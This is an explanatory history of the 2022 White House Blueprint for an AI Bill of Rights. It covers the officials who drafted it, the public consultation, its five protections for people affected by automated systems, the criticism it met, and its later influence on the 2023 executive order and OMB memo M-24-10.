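# The White House Team Behind the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

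## The office, the four officials and the year of drafting

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* is a 73-page white paper on protecting people from the harms of automated systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for a benefit. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published it on 4 October 2022 after a year of public consultation. It sets out five protections and covers any automated system that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It has no legal force. The four officials with the closest ties to it were Alondra Nelson, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Sorelle Friedler and Ami Fields-Meyer. They had a lot of help, and documents from the time show who ran the process much more clearly than who wrote each page.

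### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. OSTP also coordinates science policy across federal agencies and helps the White House budget office review federal research spending each year. It cannot make laws or issue regulations. Congress makes laws, and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, issue regulations. OSTP therefore stated in the Blueprint's legal notice that the paper was non-binding and was not government policy.

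Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, interviewed Venkatasubramanian a week after the release. Venkatasubramanian said that OSTP's staff were also limited by strict rules about how they could talk to regulators, and had to have lawyers present the whole time. He is a good source on the practice because he worked under it, though he did not explain the rule behind it. An office in that position can do little more than bring people together and publish its views.

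### The four officials and their colleagues

Nelson, a scholar of science, technology and society, came to OSTP in early 2021. She told a meeting of criminal defence lawyers in Chicago that she had spent her life in academia before joining the office to lead its first division of science and society (Nelson, 2022, *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson*). OSTP's director, the geneticist Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found that he had bullied staff. Nelson then ran the office as acting director from 18 February until 3 October, when Arati Prabhakar took over. She was in charge for more than seven of the twelve months of public work on the Blueprint, and was a deputy director again on the day it came out.

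Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, advised OSTP from May 2021 to August 2022. He had by then studied the social effects of algorithms for almost a decade, according to Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022). At OSTP he also worked on misinformation, which he thought was a much harder problem. He left about two months before the Blueprint was published and returned to Washington for the ceremony.

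Friedler was assistant director for data and democracy. She is also a computer scientist at Haverford College, where she studies the fairness and interpretability of machine learning (whether people can understand how a model reaches its results). She was once a software engineer at Google. She presented the Blueprint for the White House at the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a public discussion two months after the release. Fields-Meyer was chief of staff of Nelson's division. The clearest evidence of his role is the release announcement, in which Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer wrote that they had "led a year-long process" to develop the framework. Venkatasubramanian had already left and did not sign the announcement.

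OSTP published the Blueprint in its own name, and Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that "a whole team of us" had worked on it. OSTP's staff also included Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who had directed policy research at the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI. In her curriculum vitae, Richardson (2023) lists her post as senior policy adviser for data and democracy from July 2021 to February 2022, and says that she planned and co-led consultations with outside groups and worked on speeches and op-eds. She does not name the Blueprint, but those dates cover the op-ed that launched it and all of the public events. The trade news site MeriTalk placed her in OSTP's Technology Division, so this kind of work extended beyond Nelson's staff.

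In its press statement *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress credits Nelson with leading the Blueprint's drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption. This is the strongest claim made for any one person. Nelson was a senior fellow at the think tank at the time, and it had co-hosted one of OSTP's consultation events, but the claim fits the positions she had held. Leading the drafting doesn't necessarily mean writing the text, and the participants' accounts don't identify who wrote which passages.

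### The op-ed and its analogy

Work seems to have begun in August 2021, before anyone announced it. Nelson said in May 2022 that OSTP had been gathering views for nine months, and Venkatasubramanian spoke in October 2022 of 14 months of research and collaboration.

The public part of the work began on 8 October 2021, when Lander and Nelson (2021) announced in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, an opinion piece in WIRED, that OSTP would develop such a bill over the coming months. They first described failures of AI systems: facial recognition that led to wrongful arrests, hiring tools that could reject qualified women because a company's existing programmers were men, and a health algorithm that understated kidney disease in African Americans, which kept some from getting transplants. They argued that AI should meet the same standard as drugs and cars, which nobody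 would accept if they harmed many people.

Then came the analogy. Soon after ratifying the Constitution, Americans adopted the Bill of Rights to guard against the powerful government they had just set up. Now they had built powerful technologies, and needed protection from those. Lander and Nelson offered four candidate rights:

- to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights or liberties
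- to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias
- to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance at home, at work and in the community
- to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm

They also suggested possible ways to enforce these rights. The government could refuse to buy software that violated them, require its contractors to comply, or adopt new laws and regulations to fill gaps.

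The analogy works quite well as an argument about timing, since in both cases people create something powerful and write down its limits soon afterwards. It works less well as a description of what OSTP could deliver. The original Bill of Rights is law that courts enforce against the government, whereas OSTP could write only advice, and many of the systems in the op-ed's examples belong to private companies. Lander seems to have seen the document as a first step. According to TechTarget (2021), he said at a Stanford conference that autumn that it would serve as the basis for regulation and legislation.

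The officials also had more modest models in mind, such as the Patient's Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration issued alongside its health care reform, the Affordable Care Act. Venkatasubramanian mentioned it on the day of the release, and Nelson did so in 2026 on *Constitution Breakdown #9*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. In this looser sense, a "bill of rights" is any statement of protections that responds to a new technology or a social change, though the patients' version accompanied an act of Congress.

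It is less clear who thought of the framing. Nelson recalled in 2026 that the idea was hers, and in October 2022 Venkatasubramanian credited the op-ed to her without mentioning Lander. The byline lists both names, with Lander's first. This does not establish whose idea it was, but it shows that the director put his name to the project at the start.

### The consultation

On the day of the op-ed, OSTP also invited written comments on biometrics, meaning technology that measures people's bodies or behaviour, in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Public and Private Sector Uses* (2021). The request was broad, covering both systems that recognise a person from a face or voice and systems that infer a state of mind, such as software that judges from a webcam whether a student is paying attention. The notice named Venkatasubramanian as the contact and gave respondents until 15 January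 2022.

Venkatasubramanian recalled that critics of the wide definition told OSTP it had ignored the established meaning of "biometrics" and that the exercise was illegitimate. He expected the same trouble with "AI", which companies and agencies define broadly or narrowly to suit themselves, and the team chose to define the Blueprint's scope by a system's effects on people.

In *Listening to the American People*, an appendix to the Blueprint, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) counted 130 replies to its request for information about biometrics. They came from Clearview AI, Palantir, Google, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union, the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the Teamsters union, a group of attorneys general and private individuals, among others. OSTP commissioned an outside analysis from the Science and Technology Policy Institute,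 a federally funded research centre. Olszewski, Van Pay and colleagues (2022) delivered it that March as *Synopsis of Responses to OSTP's Request for Information*. In the full text, published by the research organisation IDA, they reported wide disagreement on how, when and where anyone should use biometrics, but some shared worries, including privacy and people's control over their own data. The count of 130 is the most solid number from the consultation, but because the replies were about biometrics, they are only indirect evidence of what the public wanted from a bill of rights covering every kind of automated system.

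The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held six online panels on the broader subject in November 2021. It was then using the working title "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society", which appears in its *Join the Effort to Create a Bill of Rights* (2021). Each panel had an outside co-host and a government moderator.

| Date (2021) | Subject | Co-host | Moderator's employer |
|---|---|---|---|
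| 15 November | Consumer rights | German Marshall Fund | Federal Trade Commission |
| 16 November | Criminal justice | Electronic Privacy Information Center | White House |
| 17 November | Equal opportunities and civil justice | Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies | Department of Labor |
| 18 November | AI and democratic values | Mozilla Foundation | Federal Trade Commission |
| 18 November | Social welfare | New America | Department of Labor |
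| 23 November | Healthcare | Center for American Progress | Department of Health and Human Services |

The panels included both sellers of these systems and people affected by them. The head of pymetrics, which makes hiring software, sat with a tenant advocate from a New York housing complex, and the head of ID.me, an identity-checking firm, sat with a legal aid lawyer from Philadelphia. Two listening sessions on biometrics, on 18 and 29 November, drew more than 300 participants in total. Only the second was in the evening, Eastern time, and all six panels were held during weekday working hours. According to The Regulatory Review's *Algorithmic Safeguards For the People and By the People* (2022), one panellist said that unless governments pay community members for their advice, they will hear only from those who can afford the time off.

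OSTP did not say how many private meetings it held, but it listed 56 companies and organisations that took part, including Meta, DeepMind, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Innocence Project and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. Some of the meetings were about the Blueprint, and others gave only general background. Nelson said in 2026 that everyone on the team had blocked out "office hours" for talking to people, and that the callers included high school students and rabbis as well as technology companies' lobbyists. She wished that more people had used the email address the op-ed gave for comments.

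It is unclear whether these conversations changed the text. Nelson said in 2026 that the team had distilled the five principles from them, but the four candidate rights in the earlier op-ed already closely resembled those principles. The best evidence of influence is the Blueprint's option to refuse an automated system and deal with a person instead. Lander and Nelson had proposed recourse after harm but no such opt-out, and panellists on equal opportunity and on social welfare asked for one. This suggests that the panels had some influence, though OSTP wrote the panel summaries itself and may have put the panellists' points into its own words.

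Friedler gave another example at the Brookings event. She said people all over the country had asked for practical help in building protections, and the team responded with the technical companion, the long second part of the Blueprint, which explains what each principle requires in practice. Venkatasubramanian, however, remembered the companion as part of the plan from the op-ed onwards. Friedler's version fits the documents better, because the op-ed contains no promise of detailed guidance for engineers.

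### Agencies, the title and the release

Speaking in Chicago on 16 May 2022, Nelson listed five expectations that match the final principles almost one for one, and promised the document "soon". In a letter two days later, now part of *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) looked forward to a release within weeks. The document did not come out until October.

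Venkatasubramanian said the wait was due to OSTP wanting every agency to be comfortable with the text, and to specific advice requiring knowledge of who in government held which powers. On hiring, for example, Alex Engler, a Brookings researcher who joined the same interview, pointed out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory screening tool but not against the firm that sold it. Venkatasubramanian added that an office in the Department of Labor can issue guidelines for any company with a federal contract. He also met some early resistance from colleagues who asked why the team was so negative about technology. He did not mention Lander's resignation as a cause of delay.

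The team tested its ideas on the agencies as it wrote. Venkatasubramanian called this "dogfooding", the software industry's word for using one's own product before customers get it. When an agency was working on a problem of its own, OSTP's staff would apply a draft idea to it and see whether the idea made sense. He described these tests only as some initial checks, and he did not say which agencies took part or what changed as a result. Letters and emails would show more, and the journalist Kate Kaye sought them in *bill of rights*, a Freedom of Information Act request for OSTP's correspondence about the Blueprint with the FTC and three other agencies.

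Even less is on record about the argument over the title. The "Bill of Rights for an Automated Society" of November 2021 had become an "AI Bill of Rights" by May 2022, when Nelson described it as a blueprint for building technologies. In October "Blueprint" was added to the title, which made the paper a plan for a bill of rights rather than the bill itself. Engler thought the name still promised too much. Venkatasubramanian, with some irony, admitted to "one or two discussions about the title" but did not say who had wanted what.

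OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, Prabhakar's second day as director. Nelson gave the date as 22 October in her 2026 interview, which is therefore a better source for how the team worked than for when things happened. When the Blueprint came out, the Center for AI and Digital Policy was still collecting signatures for a letter urging Prabhakar to carry the project forward. Nelson appeared at the ceremony with the secretaries of health and education and the heads of the employment commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the Computing Research Association's *White House Announces New Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Those four officials ran agencies that, unlike OSTP, could write or enforce rules. The administration published a list of actions by federal agencies on the same day.

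## The authors' case: five protections for people affected by automated systems

The officials behind the Blueprint thought government should start with the people a system harms, not with which technologies count as AI. "The point is who's being affected and who's hurting," Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix. He thought the label "AI," like "biometrics," was too easy to stretch or shrink. Researchers in computer vision and machine learning once avoided the term because it had a bad reputation, while people with something to sell can apply it even to logistic regression (an old statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome). Engler added in the same interview that many of the models used to decide on mortgages and car loans are quite simple, so a rule aimed at the most advanced technology would miss them.

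At the launch, Nelson (2022) also began with people who had been harmed. In *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*, she repeated the op-ed's examples of wrongful arrests and missed transplants, and added young people losing their sense of self online. These harms involved very different kinds of software. A definition broad enough to cover all of it would also cover a lot of harmless software, unless something else narrowed it.

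### The two-part scope test

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy limited the Blueprint to systems that (1) are automated and (2) have the potential to meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The first condition covers any software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform policy, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The second covers civil rights and privacy, equal opportunities in areas such as housing, credit and work, and access to resources and services such as healthcare and government benefits. The White House's *Applying the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* says the framework avoids defining AI because the technology changes quickly and simpler tools also do harm.

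Software that ranks job applicants meets both conditions, even if it doesn't use machine learning. A spreadsheet that adds up points for each qualification would too. The web hosting service behind the employer's application page is not covered, because OSTP excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as hosting, caching and data storage, that neither influences decisions nor collects data. A chess program would meet the first condition but usually not the second.

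An appendix lists systems that could be in scope, such as tenant screening, content moderation, ankle monitors and electrical grid controls. The scope also includes systems that may not exist yet, according to the White House's *Examples of Automated Systems*. ChatGPT came out eight weeks after the Blueprint, and a chatbot that advises people on their benefits would meet the test without any change in wording.

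### The five protections

Venkatasubramanian summarised the five principles for Hendrix in everyday language: technology should work, it should not discriminate or collect data "willy-nilly", it should be accountable and visible, and there should be human backup for when it fails. The technical companion makes up most of the Blueprint. According to the White House's *From Principles to Practice*, the companion covers why each principle matters, what people should expect of a system, and how existing laws or practices already put the principle into effect. OSTP meant the expectations to be a basis for more detailed standards in each sector.

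The first principle is **safe and effective systems**. OSTP cited a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms caused "alert fatigue". The companion calls for testing before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use and with the people who will operate the system. Testers should compare the system with the existing procedure, which is often a human decision, and the system should do at least as well for as long as it runs. This comparison is sensible, but it sets a low bar where the existing procedure is bad. Developers should also be willing not to deploy a system. After launch, they should check its predictions against what happened, since an operator's impression of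 its accuracy may be wrong.

The principle on **algorithmic discrimination protections** covers unjustified differences in treatment or outcomes that disfavour a legally protected group. A system can produce these differences without using anyone's race or sex. For example, one widely used healthcare algorithm predicted patients' future medical needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Researchers reduced the bias by having the algorithm predict a more direct measure of illness, such as active chronic conditions.

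OSTP wanted developers to look for proxies before launch by testing whether their data correlate with demographic traits. It also wanted them to carry out a disparity assessment, which compares a system's results across groups, and choose the version with the least adverse impact. The companion recommends that design reviews also consider people in rural areas and people in persistent poverty, whom discrimination law doesn't generally protect as such.

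Under the **data privacy** principle, an organisation should gather only the data it strictly needs for a specific purpose, set a date for deleting it, and assess the risks again before using it for anything else. OSTP does not consider clicking through terms of service meaningful consent. People who withdraw consent should be able to have their data removed, even from machine learning models built with that data, as far as the law permits. The principle also opposes continuous surveillance at work, in schools and in housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. In OSTP's example, a public housing authority installed facial recognition at the entrances to its buildings to help police identify people. Cameras recorded residents and visitors, and police could scan the videos. The companion puts the burden on the organisation that installs such a system because a visitor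 has hardly any way to refuse.

One lawyer's case shows the need for **notice and explanation**. An older, disabled client had lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the lawyer could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm. Under this principle, the client would have known in advance that the state used such a system and who was responsible for it, and would have received an explanation with the decision or soon afterwards. Lending law already requires some of this. OSTP pointed out that lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does not accept a complicated algorithm as an excuse for not doing so.

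The companion is stricter about high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where it recommends using only models whose full behaviour people can understand in advance. That would rule out most neural networks, including some that might be more accurate. OSTP chose transparency without discussing how much accuracy would be worth giving up for it.

The last principle, **human alternatives, consideration and fallback**, combines an opt-out with a right to reach a person when something goes wrong. Colorado once required people applying for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone. Many could not, and no human alternative was readily available. OSTP wanted people to be able to opt out "where appropriate", without being disadvantaged for doing so. Lawyers writing on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, objected that the Blueprint doesn't explain when an opt-out is appropriate.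 The Blueprint does give a criterion, people's reasonable expectations in a given context, but it is too vague to settle a disputed case.

The companion expects anyone reviewing an appeal to be able to overturn the system's decision, reverse its consequences and prevent the same error from happening again. In another of its cases, hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the mistake, but her doctors were afraid to override the software, and she went without pain relief. Human review is of little use if the reviewer has no authority or defers to the software, so the companion recommends training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

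### One hiring tool under all five principles

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 100 men and 100 women for the same job. It passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths benchmark in US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The software would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.80. If it passed men and women at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear by chance in only about one in a hundred such groups.

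The benchmark comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Blueprint has no numerical threshold. A ratio of 0.70 does not prove illegal discrimination, since the employer can still defend the test. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the guidelines require such an employer to conduct a formal study showing that the test is related to the job.

These guidelines may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw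 Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defended the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argued that the law's basic question, whether a screening device measures what the job requires, applies equally to software that scores résumés.

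The Blueprint expects the employer to document and justify any disparity that disfavours women, regardless of the benchmark, so a ratio of 0.85 would need an explanation too. The employer should also check for proxies for sex. If the software gives points for unbroken employment, for instance, it may be marking down women who took time off to raise children. OSTP cited a real tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce and penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The employer should try other versions of the software, and reconsider using it at all if none of them reduces the disparity enough.

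Even a tool that passed men and women at the same rate could fail the safety principle if it is bad at finding good workers. The employer would need to test whether high scorers do the job well and whether the software chooses better than its recruiters did. The employer also could not justify a criterion by showing that past hires had met it, since the companion warns against relying only on a historical connection to the outcome. Past hiring decisions may contain the bias the employer is trying to remove.

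Data privacy would limit what the software could know about the 200 applicants. Employment is one of the companion's "sensitive domains", so the employer should not sell applicants' data and, unless they agree to more, should use it only for functions that hiring strictly requires. The employer would struggle to justify searching their social media accounts. Applicants would also have to know, before or during the assessment, that software was assessing them, who had designed it and who was using it. Each rejected applicant should get an explanation clear enough to let them challenge a mistake, such as the software failing to read a degree.

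The fifth principle, which covers human alternatives, could take the employer the most time. It calls for human consideration of adverse decisions in employment, and the software rejected 98 of the 200 applicants (40 men and 58 women). If the employer took the principle literally, someone would have to review all 98 applications, which would use up much of the time the software saved. OSTP did say that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, so a quick check might be enough for some jobs, but the reviewer would still need the power to reinstate an applicant.

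OSTP described the principles as overlapping backstops, and in this example no single protection would be enough. A woman who receives an explanation learns why the software rejected her, but she can't see from it that the software passed women at 70% of the men's rate. The employer can see that pattern in the totals, but can't tell from them that the software misread one applicant's degree.

### Objections to the content

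A system is in scope only if it is automated and has a particular kind of impact, which Venkatasubramanian said depends on where and how someone uses it. He told Hendrix that this dependence on use frustrated people who wanted a list of good and bad technologies. Almost all software that people deal with meets the first condition, so the term "automated system" can look too broad to be useful when read without the second. Participants at the December 2022 discussion where Friedler presented the Blueprint also considered whether OSTP had defined the harms too broadly, according to Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*.

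He also thought that the European Union had made a big mistake by trying to define AI in its AI Act, and that the attempt would create confusion. The EU did agree on a definition and adopted the Act in 2024, but the European Commission then had to issue guidelines on what the definition covered. OSTP's approach depends instead on the word "meaningfully", which the Blueprint illustrates with many examples but gives no way to measure. Two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the Blueprint covers a tool that merely sorts applications by date.

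Another complaint was that the document dwells on harm, which the team had already heard from colleagues inside government. Venkatasubramanian answered by pointing to seat belts, saying that nobody thinks they make cars worse and that they let people drive more, and faster, in safety. OSTP made a similar argument in the companion, saying that federal vehicle standards protect the public without limiting manufacturers' ability to innovate. The document's foreword also praises software that helps farmers grow food and predicts storm paths.

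The comparison supports the claim that an industry can thrive under safety rules, but it is weaker evidence that these particular safeguards are worth their cost. A seat belt is one cheap device, whereas the companion recommends public consultation, testing, monitoring, independent evaluation and regular reports. OSTP did not estimate what all this would cost a small company. The case for the safeguards is strongest with systems like the sepsis model, where testing would have shown that the product did not work as advertised.

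Critics had a stronger case on police and national security. In the legal notice, OSTP wrote that the principles do not "prohibit or limit any lawful activity" by the government, including police, national security and intelligence work. For police, "notice may not be appropriate, or may need to be adjusted" to protect sources and methods. National security and defence require "alternative, compatible safeguards through existing policies", and the Blueprint can inform those policies only "where feasible". National security includes some law enforcement and homeland security work, so the boundary between police and national security work is unclear. Even outside these areas, the principles may be inappropriate "in whole or in part" where a system serves an agency's mission.

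Brookings said the Blueprint's greatest limitation may be its treatment of law enforcement, because facial recognition has led to false arrests and people of color bear a disproportionate share of the harm. Upturn, a group that works on technology and justice, objected to a "different, softer set of rules and principles" for police and security agencies, as quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. The article also noted that the Blueprint, unlike the EU's AI Act, does not ban technologies that pose an unacceptable risk.

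OSTP answered, also in the legal notice, that agencies remain subject to courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies, including a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government and the ethical principles of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Blueprint does address policing in places. Its appendix lists predictive policing, licence plate readers and real-time facial recognition, and the companion opposes letting software directly intervene in sentencing without human consideration.

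But Venkatasubramanian himself gave critics reason to doubt that existing oversight is enough. He told Hendrix that there was "very little governance" of AI in law enforcement, even though people understood the concerns well. Some of these tools analyse mixtures of several people's DNA. He said police often use the tools during an investigation, before anyone has to present evidence in court. Judicial oversight may therefore come late, or never if the case doesn't reach court. The 2020 order is a weak substitute because it doesn't cover national security or defence, and Engler found that agencies' lists of their own AI systems gave very little information. The carve-outs thus leave people least protected in an area where a mistake can put them in jail.

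Engler also found gaps in the sectors that the government planned to tackle, including access to higher education and insurance, such as life and car insurance. He based this on the agency actions listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the fact sheet that accompanied the Blueprint. The Blueprint itself covers both sectors. Its appendix names admissions algorithms, health insurance underwriting and insurance risk assessments, and its privacy chapter warns that a life insurer might use someone's social media posts to set their rates. The planned actions probably had a gap in insurance because states, rather than federal agencies, regulate most of the industry.

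## The dispute over a document without legal force, and what became of it

Even people who liked the five principles disagreed about what a paper without legal force could achieve. Its authors called it a start, some reporters thought it would change nothing, and business groups and senior House Republicans thought it went too far.

### Toothless, or too much

Common Dreams (2022) reported that Khari Johnson of WIRED called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech" because it was a nonbinding white paper. In a headline for the tech publication Protocol, Kate Kaye criticized the Blueprint's lack of specific recommendations for AI rules. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* also found no meaningful way to enforce it. The name added to the disappointment. Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told dot.LA that calling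 it a bill of rights was "grandiose", though he was glad of the attention to algorithmic bias. Engler told Hendrix that it was "probably a communications error" to put that title on a long advisory document.

But Engler thought OSTP was the wrong office to blame for the Blueprint's lack of enforcement. In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, he argued that enforcement would always fall to federal agencies, and that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth". He told Hendrix that only Congress could give the government power over search engines and recommender systems. This is a fair defence of OSTP, but Johnson's main point still holds, since the Blueprint gave the largest technology companies no new rules to follow.

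Engler's own criticism was about steps the White House could have taken without Congress. President Trump's 2020 order required agencies to list their AI systems, but the lists were thin because the officials who wrote the instructions asked only for the department, the system's name and a description, and almost every department gave nothing more. The Trump budget office had also asked agencies how their existing powers applied to AI. At least seven departments did not reply, and the Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. Only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a useful answer, citing 12 statutes. Engler faulted the Biden administration for not following up on either request, and OSTP for not publishing a list of its own next steps. Venkatasubramanian agreed that the agencies had failed to deliver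 on schedule.

The US Chamber of Commerce had the opposite worry. It warned that the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage", according to WRAL TechWire, and said it preferred voluntary frameworks. The Blueprint was voluntary too, so the Chamber was presumably thinking of what might follow. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), sent two weeks after the release, it made four objections:

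- OSTP had not consulted openly enough, and its only formal request for information was about biometrics.
- The definition of an automated system was too broad and open-ended.
- Outside auditors and journalists should not get unfiltered access to AI systems while there were no agreed standards for auditing them.
- Data privacy and AI were separate issues.

The Chamber was right about the request for information, though it had taken part in the consultation. Its point about auditing was also reasonable in 2022. The privacy objection is weaker, because organisations usually need people's data to score them with software.

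### The quarrel over NIST's framework

In 2020, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Days before NIST published the final version on 26 January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairs of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to Prabhakar about the framework and the Blueprint. They asked 17 questions and said the two documents conflicted on "fundamental issues like defining AI" and on what makes a system trustworthy. ExecutiveGov (2023) dates their letter to 19 January, and MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* dates it to the following day.

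The chairmen also objected to OSTP's process. NIST had held workshops and published several drafts for comment, and they wrote that "OSTP failed to do that for the Blueprint", according to FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework*. Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the definitions were inconsistent. She wasn't sure this mattered much while the Blueprint was non-binding, but said it would once someone used the definitions to impose requirements or liability. An unnamed expert complained that OSTP had not distinguished between companies that build a system and companies that use it.

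Nelson replied at the launch of NIST's framework that the two documents were complementary, and that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint. FedScoop reported Prabhakar's written answer in August, in *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She said the documents were "not contradictory" because the Blueprint doesn't define AI.

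She was right about the definition, but the documents differ more importantly in how they treat risk. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, point out that NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation willing to accept a lot of risk can follow NIST's framework and do very little. OSTP named the effects on people that call for protection, however much risk the organisation is willing to accept. A company could follow both documents, so they don't contradict each other, but a careless company would have to do very different things to follow each one.

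The complaint of overreach continued after this exchange. A subcommittee of Comer's committee held a hearing titled *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) on 21 March 2024. A week later, the budget office turned parts of the Blueprint into rules for agencies.

### The case for a start

Venkatasubramanian accepted that the Blueprint was non-binding. "This is a start. This is not the end," he told Hendrix. He thought the document might never have appeared if the team had aimed for a law. He wanted agencies to use it in their guidance, campaigners to promote it and state legislators to write it into their own rules, without waiting for Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union also welcomed it as a step.

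Engler mostly agreed, because he preferred agencies to deal with AI one problem at a time. His best example in Lawfare was house valuation. Automated valuation software makes larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods, but human appraisers also contribute to the problem. A group of agencies led by the housing department had planned action on both, whereas a general law on algorithms might have covered only the software. Under this approach, however, an agency can also choose to do nothing, and Engler saw almost no activity in federal law enforcement.

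This defence of the Blueprint amounts to a prediction that agencies and states would build on it. Events since then allow a partial test.

### What reached the 2023 order and the 2024 memo

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a very long order on AI, on 30 October 2023. In its text, the White House named the Blueprint among the "important steps" that the administration would build on. That alone would have been a courtesy. But Biden also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to require minimum safeguards wherever the government's use of AI affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, where appropriate, practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework:

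- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of data
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring systems after launch
- offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions

OMB issued the safeguards on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December to apply them or stop using the AI in question, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. OMB's authority came from Congress as well as from the order, since laws from 2020 and 2022 required guidance of this kind. OMB had a 26-page draft ready two days after Biden signed the order. Some memo would probably have appeared even without the Blueprint.

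The Blueprint did shape what was in it, though. Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts and found a good deal of shared wording. This is much better evidence of influence than similar principles would be, because ideas such as fairness, transparency and privacy were already common. Each appeared in more than half of the 84 sets of AI principles that researchers compared in 2019. Both documents sort the effects that matter into the same three groups, with only slight differences in wording. Both call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices, when available", in conditions that "mirror as closely as possible" those of real use. Both also call for a "fallback and escalation system" for people who want to contest a result.

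Friedler worked on both documents, so she has an interest in their legacy, but any reader can check the matching sentences. Together with Biden's instruction, those sentences show that the memo borrowed directly from the Blueprint. The memo's public inventories of agencies' AI also fit the Blueprint's principle of notice, but they come from Trump's 2020 order and the 2022 law.

OMB also changed what it borrowed. The Blueprint covers any system that could meaningfully affect people, whereas M-24-10 applied its rights protections only where the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision. A score that a caseworker glances at among many other papers might be covered by the Blueprint but not by M-24-10. For systems that failed testing, OSTP had said only that not deploying them should be one of the options. Under M-24-10, an agency should not use a system unless testing showed that it would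 bring the expected benefits and that the agency could control the risks well enough.

The OMB memo included four of the five principles in some form but largely left out data privacy. According to Friedler and Selbst, some officials believed that the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient, and a different part of OMB handled privacy.

Agencies then had to report what they had done, and the results were mixed. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses of AI, 145 of which affected rights or safety, and obtained extensions for almost all of those 145. Its staff were frank in the assessments they did complete, writing, for example, that a model for predicting veterans' suicide risk was getting less accurate and that doctors might rely on it too much. The Justice Department listed 240 uses, 140 of which affected rights or safety, and took no extensions. For every system in use that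 it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". It did this even for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, although a study the department had funded raised concerns about the technology.

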